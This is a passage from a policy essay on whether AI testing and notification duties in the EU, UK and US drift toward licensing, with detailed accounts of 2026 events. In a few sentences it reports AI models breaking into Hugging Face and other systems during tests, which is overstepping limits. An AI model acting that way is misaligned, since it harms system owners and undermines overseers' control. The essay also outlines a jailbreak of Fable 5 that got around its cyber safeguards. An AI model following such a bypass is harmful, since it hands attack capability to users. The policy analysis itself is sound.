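Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with certain duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

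Oddly, Article 93 sets a stricter condition for requesting risk reduction than for requesting a recall. The Commission can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". For a recall, it only has to find the request "necessary and appropriate", a condition that applies to every measure in the article. EU courts would probably expect stronger grounds for a recall than for a minor repair, although Article 93 does not require them.

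Although the measures are called requests, *Article 101* allows fines for companies that intentionally or negligently fail to comply with them, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to withholding information or access, but Christoph gives a lower figure of 1% for those violations. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

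Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Other decisions come under Article 94. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model* explains that this article borrows its safeguards from general product law. Officials must give reasons and normally hear the company first, but they can skip the hearing in urgent cases.

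The July procedural rules also let the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including an order that keeps an unreleased model off the market. To do this, the Commission must find an urgent risk of serious damage and evidence that at first sight points to a breach of the Act (a prima facie finding of an infringement).

Critics can fairly point to this clause as a sign of escalation, since the Commission spelled out a power to block releases before it had enforced the Act against anyone. The AI Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention interim measures. They authorize the Commission to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines, and a company could argue in court that an emergency ban is neither. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's availability, so the new rules only set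 out how to do so quickly. A committee of member states backed the rules, but Parliament did not vote on them.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model that is ready on day 0, wants to sell it in Europe. The developer notifies the Commission during training, sends its Model Report on day 0 and releases Heron the same day. If the Office never replies, Heron stays on sale.

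If the Office finds on day 20 that Heron can help a beginner attack a water system, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. For an emergency order, the Office would also need evidence that the developer had broken the Act. The dangerous capability alone might not be enough, since the developer could have tested Heron carefully and still missed it.

The EU therefore combines visibility duties with a power to stop models. This is not licensing, because a developer can release a model without waiting for the regulator's approval. The AI Act does require something close to a permit for some of the AI systems it calls high-risk, such as those in certain regulated products, which an outside body must assess before they go on sale. It does not extend that requirement to general-purpose models.

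Further questions from the Office do not automatically affect a release either. When Frances Kelsey told Merrell that its thalidomide application was incomplete, the company had to keep waiting because the law already required it to wait before selling the drug. An AI developer can answer the Office's questions while its model is on sale. It risks a fine if it misses the deadline or gives misleading answers, but unanswered questions are not themselves grounds for a ban.

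A company might still choose to wait. In June 2023 Google postponed the European launch of its Bard chatbot after Ireland's data protection regulator said it had not received a detailed briefing or the privacy documents it wanted. European privacy law did not require Google to get the regulator's permission. Google launched Bard in the EU a month later, after holding discussions with the regulator and adding privacy information and controls.

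The Bard case is the best reason to take de facto licensing seriously in Europe. When a European regulator raises questions about a model, the company has two reasons to delay its launch there. It can still sell the model everywhere else, so it loses less by waiting than it would if an American agency raised the same questions. The possible fine also depends on worldwide turnover, so going ahead in Europe can put money earned elsewhere at risk.

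How far they favor it probably depends on the kind of question. A developer has little reason to hold back a model because of a questionnaire that dozens of its competitors have also received. If the Office demanded one model's weights a week before launch and mentioned a possible infringement, the company's lawyers would very likely advise it to wait. Google's delay of its chatbot shows that a large company will sometimes wait for a European regulator's questions to be settled when no law requires it to. But that is a single case involving a different regulator and a different law, so it cannot show how often developers would wait for the Office.

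Delay also exposes the Office to political criticism. European businesses would notice if American customers regularly got new models months before they did, and governments that want a stronger European AI industry would complain. Officials who know this may be reluctant to send detailed questions just before a launch.

### Enforcement since August 2026

In March 2026, before the Commission could impose fines, an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones had hesitated to share information, including the summary of their training data (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The law already required them to publish that summary, which suggests that a legal duty without fines gave the Office limited visibility.

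The Office also had few people to read what the companies sent. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Office can also call on its scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford.

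If tens of models pass the threshold, 36 people can't examine each one closely. But this staff shortage doesn't delay releases, unlike the one at the Environmental Protection Agency that delayed new chemicals after 2016.

The enforcement powers took effect on August 2, shortly after OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, urged the Office to use its powers more actively and complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

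The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia and were the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. A Commission spokesman quoted in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) said most of the questions concerned safety and copyright. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, notes that companies with systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55.

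The Commission describes such requests as a preliminary step before a possible investigation. It had not announced a formal case against any of the companies by early December, although four months is a short time. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X within months of gaining similar powers over large online platforms, but that none of its early platform cases led to a fine in the first year.

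The EU had also amended the AI Act in the week before enforcement began, through a simplifying law called the Digital Omnibus that took effect on July 27. The law postponed the duties for high-risk systems and reduced paperwork for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the AI Office became solely responsible for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office may therefore supervise both a company's model and the chatbot built on it.

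The Omnibus did not change the articles on notification, information, evaluations and stop powers, so the powers that took effect in August are the ones Parliament approved in 2024. Apart from the clause on interim measures, the EU is not yet an example of escalation, because its visibility duties and its stop power were in the same law from the beginning.

### Testing by agreement in the UK

The British government set up a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. At a summit at Bletchley Park the same month, leading developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, supported the idea of governments testing models before release. The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in 2025.

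Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had still not given the UK institute early access. But by the end of that year, the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release.

AISI has more than 100 technical staff, far more than the EU's evaluation unit, but no legal power to demand access to a model. The developer chooses which version to share and how long testers have to examine it. If AISI found before release that Heron could help attack a water system, it could explain the problem to the developer and suggest fixes, but the developer could still release Heron unchanged without breaking any rule on frontier models. The developer would also face no penalty for refusing to let AISI test Heron at all.

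The institute has said that it is not a regulator, that it does not certify models as safe, and that developers make the release decisions. This makes de facto licensing less likely. AISI gives AI companies no sign-off like the FDA letter that developers of modified crops wait for. A developer might still delay a release to fix a problem AISI found, as it might after a warning from its own staff.

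The weakness of these agreements is that companies can stop cooperating, as American developers did for 17 days in autumn 2026 at the White House's request. In the same position, the EU could at least have cited Article 92, though a company might have disputed whether it applied before release.

### The law Britain promised

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The new Labour government said in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for legislation, that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation for those companies. That November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a law within the next year would make the voluntary testing agreements binding.

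Ministers then put the bill off, and in June 2025 the Guardian reported a further delay of at least a year while they considered a broader law that would also cover copyright. By the autumn of 2026 Parliament had still not given AISI a right to test models.

Three years of voluntary testing have not led to licensing, or even to a statutory testing duty, but this gives its defenders only weak evidence against the slippery-slope objection. The ten older notification regimes escalated about once per 85 years of operation. At that rate, a regime would have about a 96% chance of going three years without becoming a licensing system. Even if the risk for AI were five times as high, the chance would still be more than 80%.

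Britain may also have delayed the promised law for reasons that had little to do with testing. Ministers wanted to attract AI investment and stay on good terms with a US administration that disliked regulation, and they were caught up in the dispute over copyright. A government with other priorities might have passed the law in 2025.

Pressure for new powers now comes partly from the limits of voluntary testing. AISI showed that government testers could find vulnerabilities, then lost access to the models it wanted to test. This partly supports the critics, because a useful voluntary program gave Parliament a reason to consider a compulsory one. But the House of Commons committee that examined British AI law asked for a statutory right of access and a power to restrict or halt deployment. If Parliament granted both, Britain would have roughly the powers the EU has now, and developers could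 still release models without prior approval.

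## The United States in 2026: from voluntary access to control over releases

For most of 2024 and 2025, US government testers, like their British counterparts, examined new models when developers let them. By July 2026, OpenAI was holding back a finished model until officials told it to go ahead.

### The reporting duty of 2023 and the testing agreements

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, created the first federal reporting requirement for frontier models. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to report its training plans, its measures for protecting the weights, and its safety test results to the Commerce Department. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. The order gave the government access to information, but companies did not have to wait for a response before releasing a model.

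In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump rescinded the order. The reporting requirement had lasted less than 15 months and had not led to licensing. It would have been harder to cancel if it had been set by statute.

Voluntary testing continued after the change of president. Under agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, the testers now called CAISI get major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not make the test results public and left out some frontier developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their own agreements in May 2026. The James Madison Institute argued that month that voluntary tests already gave the administration what it needed without coercive authority. In June 2026, after nearly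 two years of testing, the government for the first time asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

### From Mythos to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched that ability by early May. By then the White House was considering a formal role in vetting new models. Some officials wanted the government to see each model before its release but have no power to block it.

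The draft order that leaked later that month was about that mild. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe a voluntary 90-day window, a classified benchmark run by the National Security Agency (NSA), and a sentence disclaiming any licensing requirement. The White House invited company leaders to a signing ceremony on May 21 but called it off about three hours beforehand, when some were already in the air. David Sacks had phoned Trump that morning and reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary review could become de facto licensing and give China the lead. Days earlier, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 figures from the president's movement had pressed him in the other direction, urging him to make testing mandatory.

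On June 2, Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework and lets the NSA's director decide which models are covered. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model still in development was covered, give the government up to 30 days with it before any outside partner, a shorter window than the draft's, and "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners". Section 3(c) keeps the draft's disclaimer.

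The order counts as testing access because a developer can release a model even if officials never give a decision. Officials have at most 30 days to examine the model. The clause about partners goes further, since it gives officials a say in who uses a model first.

Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system this way. It would have needed an existing statute, which the order did not invoke, or a new one from Congress. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* pointed out that the order nonetheless built the "scaffolding" for a mandatory system by creating a government benchmark for when a model has become dangerous. These points are compatible, because a benchmark makes licensing easier to run but doesn't make it legal. Officials with legal authority from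 another source could also use the benchmark.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, a week after the order. Fable runs on the Mythos model but has safeguards meant to keep users from its hacking skills. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to a limited group. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AISI, private testers and company staff had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to defeat the safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, a method that broadly disables the safeguards.

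After the launch, experts at Amazon and five other companies found a way around the safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which is sympathetic to the administration, reports that this workaround unlocked the model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic says the finding was much less serious. By its account, the technique was to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, which turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find. The law firm Steptoe adds that in one case the model also showed how to exploit a flaw.

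On June 12, Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals, inside the United States or abroad, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not explain what the danger was. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

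The two sides disagree about what happened in the preceding hours. Sources in and around the government told Fox Business that Anthropic dismissed the first warnings. A source close to the company told Fox that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

The government did not publish the directive or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says it most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a license for a particular activity. Commerce had fairly regularly used this power on companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly.

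If that is right, the directive worked first as a stop power and then as a license requirement. When it arrived, Fable had been lawfully on sale for three days, much as Heron was when the agency discovered its hazard. From June 12 on, the model had to stay offline until Commerce acted. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called this the preclearance regime that the June order had disclaimed. The disclaimer could not prevent such a regime because it limited only what one section of the order authorized.

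Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic fell short. A dispute over one jailbreak therefore led to commitments about models Anthropic had not yet released, which the government could enforce by reimposing controls it had just used.

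### GPT-5.6 and the green light

OpenAI began its limited release of GPT-5.6 on June 26, after showing the model to the government for about a month, Axios reported. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had asked OpenAI to start with a small group. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder. The company's public announcement was vaguer. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) describe OpenAI sending names and officials giving feedback in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. Steptoe notes that there was no public list of the chosen companies and no way to apply.

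The request changed OpenAI's plans. In a public post that the Center for American Progress quotes, Altman wrote that the company had intended an open launch. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected officials to approve each customer.

A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that it now did so with models of that caliber. Nobody had reported a failure in the model's safeguards. OpenAI said the model had not crossed the "critical" threshold in its own safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model had found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but had not built a complete attack by itself.

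Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, a source told Axios. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a source confirmed the administration's green light on July 7, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public two days later. OpenAI itself spoke of a green light from government leaders, according to Fortune (2026). Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and said the company had made many changes during the talks. OpenAI's own words matter more than an anonymous official's because de facto licensing depends on whether developers think they need permission.

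### Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

On July 14 the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that section 2(d) of the June order had called for (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). Its stated purpose is to find and confirm flaws in critical infrastructure and get them repaired. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* links the program to CNBC's report that month on White House control over access, and adds that the government would have to explicitly approve Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists.

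A White House official answered that participation was voluntary and that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases". Section 2(d) does not mention choosing a model's users. The clause about selecting partners is in section 3 and uses the word "collaborate". If CNBC's two sources were right, the government had moved from collaboration to approval in about six weeks, although the text had not changed.

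The framework for reviewing models was due on August 1. On August 3 an official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House showed the framework to a group of companies the next day and had no plans to publish it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the decision not to publish "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

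Some of the framework's contents leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk, although a person familiar with the briefing said it did not clearly define either condition. Developers can hand over a nearly finished model for up to 30 days for review by a mixed group of officials rather than a single agency. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and the company's employees would have limited access to it. Limiting their access would make the framework more than a visibility arrangement, because it would restrict internal use.

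The framework exempts open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). This is an odd choice for a security program, since open models can't be recalled once they are released. Some open developers dislike the exemption because, they told Nolan, customers might prefer closed models that seemed to have the government's approval. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that open-source developers were largely absent when the White House previewed the rules, and that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the rules published.

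They were still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This had become a practical question that autumn, when AISI lost its early access to new models because the White House wanted to test them first.

Secrecy also hides the most important term, which is what happens if officials have not responded when the 30 days end. If a company releases its model on day 31, outsiders cannot tell whether it was waiting for the period to end or for officials to approve the release.

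### The September accord

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only a start. Sacks celebrated it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

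On December 3 the White House added deadlines, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Under these safety commitments, a company that has hired its auditor can release a model without government approval. Making a favorable audit a condition of release would take a further step, as it would have with the yearly audit in SB 1047.

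The accord followed a series of incidents much worse than the Fable jailbreak. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic and Meta then disclosed break-ins by their own models during tests. Trump chose self-policing over a formal approval rule, which suggests that government access to models does not lead steadily to control over them. However, the break-ins happened during testing, before release, so approving releases was perhaps not the obvious remedy, and the secret framework remained in place alongside the accord. Still, the government's strongest use of its power in 2026 followed the Fable jailbreak, one of the year's smaller scares.

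### Whether officials were granting licenses

The White House's statement that it gives no approvals accurately describes the law, since neither Congress nor the June order has required permission to release a model. The statement is harder to reconcile with how GPT-5.6 was released.

| Step | What it rested on | If officials stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements, from 2024 | Voluntary agreements | Developer could release |
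| Executive Order 14409, June 2 | Voluntary framework | Developer could release once its offer of access ended |
| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | Probably the 2018 export law | Models stayed offline |
| GPT-5.6 preview, June 26 | A request | OpenAI could lawfully release but waited |
| Framework, August | The June order | Unpublished |
| Accord, September 29 | A signed pledge | Developer could release |

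Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together did. He sees the June directive as an implicit threat behind every later request, which makes the program voluntary in name only. He seems right about how the steps are related, because a request from officials who have just forced a competitor's best model offline is hard to refuse. OpenAI called the limited preview its "strongest path" to broad release, and a company that expected refusal to delay the release by more than 13 days would have reasoned the same way. But Conner infers the motive from the timing. OpenAI never said that it feared a directive, and it had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic received one.

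Critics on the right reached a similar verdict. Adam Thierer of R Street called the August framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Dean Ball argued that the country had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Ball favors a review period, and so objects more to arbitrary control than to government testing. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball has since announced a move to OpenAI to build a policy team, and so now has a stake in the question.

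Several critics objected most to the lack of any standard. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get licensed. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration, blamed a lack of preparation. Khan told Politico, as quoted by PYMNTS, that officials had dismissed the risks and hired no experts, and were left with an "almost vibes-based system".

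Anthropic supports giving the government the power to block unsafe releases, even though it has more to complain about than any other company. It wants a statute to create that power, and it wants the process to be transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It also warned that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, the same standard would halt nearly all new frontier models, because it doubts that any developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

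Calling the whole system de facto licensing probably goes a little too far, because the public evidence from the summer is mixed. OpenAI is a clear case, since it waited for a signal. Anthropic had released Fable 5 before anyone objected, but formal controls meant it could restore the model only with Commerce's consent. Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, which could be either de facto licensing or plain testing access.

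### What moved officials from testing to control

Sacks warned in May that voluntary review could become licensing, and by early July a company was waiting for official consent. The Foundation for American Innovation post cites the Fable directive and the limits on GPT-5.6 as proof of what its author had argued when Trump signed the order, that it established a preapproval regime. Both predictions were fairly accurate about the outcome, but whether the order or the testing caused it differs between the two companies.

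Early access explains little of what happened in Anthropic's case. The legal power behind Lutnick's letter was eight years old and unrelated to the June order, whose framework did not yet exist. Government testers had examined Fable before the launch, and the launch went ahead. The alarming information came afterward, from Amazon and other outside companies. If the testers had never seen Fable, Amazon could still have found the jailbreak and Lutnick could still have sent the letter.

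Two points favor the critics. Fox Business' sources say the government had told Anthropic that Fable would be the first test case for the new order, so officials may have judged the company's response against expectations the order had created. CAISI, Commerce's own AI lab, may also have made the controls easier to operate. It tested Fable's new filter before the model came back, and a department without such a lab would have had trouble setting technical conditions for a return. This fits Volokh's argument that one step can make the next easier, though the lab may also have shortened the ban.

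A rival explanation for the directive is Anthropic's feud with the government, which had nothing to do with testing. In February Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not accept the Pentagon's contract terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in March the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the directive as further punishment, and that Ball could not tell whether it was punishment or extreme caution about national security. The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens this explanation, since OpenAI had no such feud. But the feud may partly account for why Anthropic got a legal order rather than a request.

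Early access played a larger role in OpenAI's case. Officials could compare GPT-5.6 with Mythos before its launch because OpenAI had shown them the model, and they could not have asked for a limited release without knowing that a release was coming. They also acted on less evidence than with Fable, citing GPT-5.6's general capability rather than a demonstrated way around its safeguards. This is the best evidence from 2026 for premise 1 of the slippery-slope objection, because officials used their early access to a model to restrict it.

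Access cannot be the whole explanation even there, since CAISI had been receiving unreleased models for almost two years without any such request. The obvious change in that time was in what the models could do. Ball dates the informal regime from Mythos, which came out almost two months before the order. The speed of the escalation also suggests that something other than access was at work. The shortest of the four older escalations, in medical devices, took 14 years. The main mechanisms of gradual escalation, such as an agency slowly gathering staff and allies, had no time to operate in ten days or even five weeks. A sudden fear of hacking and an existing broad legal power explain the pace much better.

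### The summer without the order

Some control over releases in the summer of 2026 would have been likely even if Trump had dropped the order for good after Sacks's call. The CAISI agreements would have remained, and OpenAI would have kept showing GPT-5.6 to officials, which it seems to have started doing in late May, before Trump signed anything. Mythos would have been just as good at hacking, the export law would have been just as broad, and Lutnick would have had the same reasons to call both companies.

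The chance of such control without the order, *p*₀, was high. Nobody can measure it, but a figure much below one half would be hard to defend. If it was 80%, the order could have added at most 20 percentage points. The order's contribution was probably narrower. It gave officials the terms "covered models" and "trusted partners", and it gave OpenAI a reason to present the limited preview as a temporary step toward an agreed process.

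Without any early access, officials would have learned what GPT-5.6 could do when the public did. They might have let it pass, since nobody had shown that its safeguards failed, or they might have treated it as they treated Fable. Anthropic's customers lost Fable without warning after they had begun to use it, and Americans lost it along with the foreigners whom the directive named. OpenAI's customers had to wait 13 days for GPT-5.6, but this was before they had started using it, and about 20 companies had access in the meantime. Judging from these two cases, early access made it easier for officials to intervene without evidence of a specific failure, but it also made the intervention less damaging.

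## Would approval be worse than having no visibility?

Premise 3 of the slippery-slope objection is that approval would be worse than no visibility. Critics rarely argue for it, perhaps because they are comparing a license with a notice, which is clearly less burdensome. The premise instead compares licensing with the government learning about a model when the public does. If licensing is better than that, then *L*, the harm from approval in the earlier calculation, is negative. Refusing a visibility duty would then make no sense, even if the duty were certain to lead to licensing.

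### What a right to refuse adds

A government with only visibility can find a serious hazard and have no power to stop the release. Fines help less than they might seem to. Anderljung and colleagues point out that fines penalize a developer after it has broken a rule, whereas a license requires it to show compliance first, as in air travel, power generation and banking. Fines also may not deter a company that expects to go bankrupt if it loses a race.

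Voluntary arrangements have a similar gap. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues that they bind only companies that want to cooperate, and do not cover a developer that is reckless, answers to a foreign adversary or later changes its mind. The center's director, Mike Posner, was among those who proposed FDA-style vetting before Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, raised the idea in spring 2026.

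These arguments support some power to stop a model, which need not be a license. An example with invented numbers shows when a license would add much. Suppose a new model gives its users 100 units of benefit a month beyond what older models give them, and approval takes two months. One model in 100 is dangerous, and government tests catch half of the dangerous ones. Leave aside harmless models that officials wrongly refuse. Approval then costs 200 units per model and prevents, on average, 0.5% of the harm *H* that a dangerous model would do. It beats having no government involvement only if

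0.005*H* > 200, that is, if *H* > 40,000,

or about 33 years of the model's benefits. A pandemic started with a model's help might well do that much harm. A series of ordinary data thefts would not.

Suppose the government instead has a stop power and runs the same tests just after release. If a tenth of the harm occurs before officials have a hosted model switched off, approval prevents only that additional tenth, and *H* has to exceed 400,000 units to justify the delay. If the developer has published the weights, the stop power prevents almost no harm, and the threshold falls back to 40,000.

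The case for approval is therefore much stronger for published weights than for hosted models. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which argues that requiring approval would be constitutional in the United States, separates three points at which a government could require it: training, the release of weights, and access through a company's own servers. A legislature could require approval only for the release of weights, and only for models above a certain level of tested capability. But the whole burden would fall on open developers, and a foreign company could still publish its weights without US approval.

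### Carpenter and Ezell's conditions

*An FDA for AI?* (2024), by the FDA historian Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, defines approval regulation as a product license combined with a required minimum of experiments, where the license depends at least partly on the results. The experiments matter as much as the veto because they produce knowledge that nobody would otherwise have paid for. Drug companies run expensive controlled trials because the FDA can refuse a drug without them. They would have no such reason to run trials if the agency granted licenses for completed forms.

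Carpenter and Ezell doubt that simply copying this arrangement would suit frontier AI. The first problem they raise is defining the product. A pill sold in a pharmacy is the same as the pill tested in the trial, but customers can retrain a model, connect it to other software or give it new instructions, and any of these changes may make it behave quite differently. An agency would have to decide which versions its approval covered.

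They also doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of the harms. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risks with known probabilities. Researchers can use a drug trial to estimate how many patients in 1,000 will suffer liver damage, but no comparable experiment gives the chance that a company will lose control of a model. The testers also may not know which harm to look for.

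A model may also harm people who don't use it. Patients bear most of the risk of a new drug, so a trial on volunteers reveals much of it. Officials would learn little about the danger to cyberattack victims from a trial with the model's customers, because the victims never chose to use the model. Finally, responsibility is more scattered for AI than for drugs. A drug maker controls most of the steps that determine whether its pill is safe, whereas one company trains a model, another adapts it, a third sells an application, and a criminal supplies the instructions.

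These doubts suggest that approval should work when the product is stable, experiments can measure its harms, its effects show up in the trial, and a company can answer for the result. Frontier AI meets these conditions unevenly. The NYU center thinks cyber capability is the best candidate, because a model either exploits a given vulnerability or it doesn't, while its ability to help build a biological weapon is much harder to judge. Even a good cyber test leaves the problem of altered versions of the model. Harm that spreads to bystanders makes trials less informative, but it is also a standard reason to regulate strictly, because buyers have little reason to avoid it.

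Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval later. They think regulators could overcome some of these difficulties by learning from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests. That is sensible advice, but it is also close to what the critics fear. A government that follows it would deliberately use milder duties to learn how to run a licensing system, which is one of the mechanisms Volokh describes.

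### Delay, weak tests, incumbents and politics

Delay probably does more harm in AI than in medicine. A successful drug can sell for decades, so a year of review takes up a small share of its useful life. A frontier model may be out of date within months. If AI reviews ran as late as those for new chemicals, few people might still want a model by the time its developer got permission to release it. Regulation could also burden research into reliability and safety, as Anderljung and colleagues worry, which would aggravate the problem that regulation is supposed to solve.

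*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that companies plan training runs for a long time and assess the risks anyway, so sharing the assessment with officials would add little work. That is a fair point about paperwork, but it doesn't address the main burden of approval, which is the time a company spends waiting for an answer.

Approval also depends on tests that may miss the danger. Government testers found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 before its launch, but other companies got around its safeguards within days. An agency that relied on those tests would have approved Fable, and customers might then have trusted it more. But an agency that knew its tests were weak could make the opposite mistake and demand perfect jailbreak resistance, which Anthropic doubts any developer can provide.

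Large companies can meet such demands more easily than small ones. Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can strengthen incumbents. They also warn of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. They trace this risk to a shortage of expertise, because officials who don't understand a technology have to rely on what its makers tell them. Their remedies include waiting periods before former regulators can work for the companies, and subsidies to help smaller developers comply.

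The last worry is political misuse. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) asked whether the June directive against Anthropic was retaliation, and Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) described an administration reaching for "ever more drastic levers of state power" over AI, and over Anthropic in particular. Defenders of approval can reply that the administration acted without a licensing law, and that a statute with published criteria would have restrained it. That seems right about an open attack on a company, but a license makes quieter pressure easier. In June the government had to send a letter that Anthropic could publicize and might have challenged. Under a licensing law, officials who disliked a company could leave its application unanswered.

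### New drugs after 1962

The best-known measurement of the downside of requiring approval comes from the 1962 drug amendments. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with an active ingredient that companies had not sold before. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to estimate how the number introduced each year depended on the earlier size of the drug market, then used that relationship to predict how many would have appeared after 1962 under the old law.

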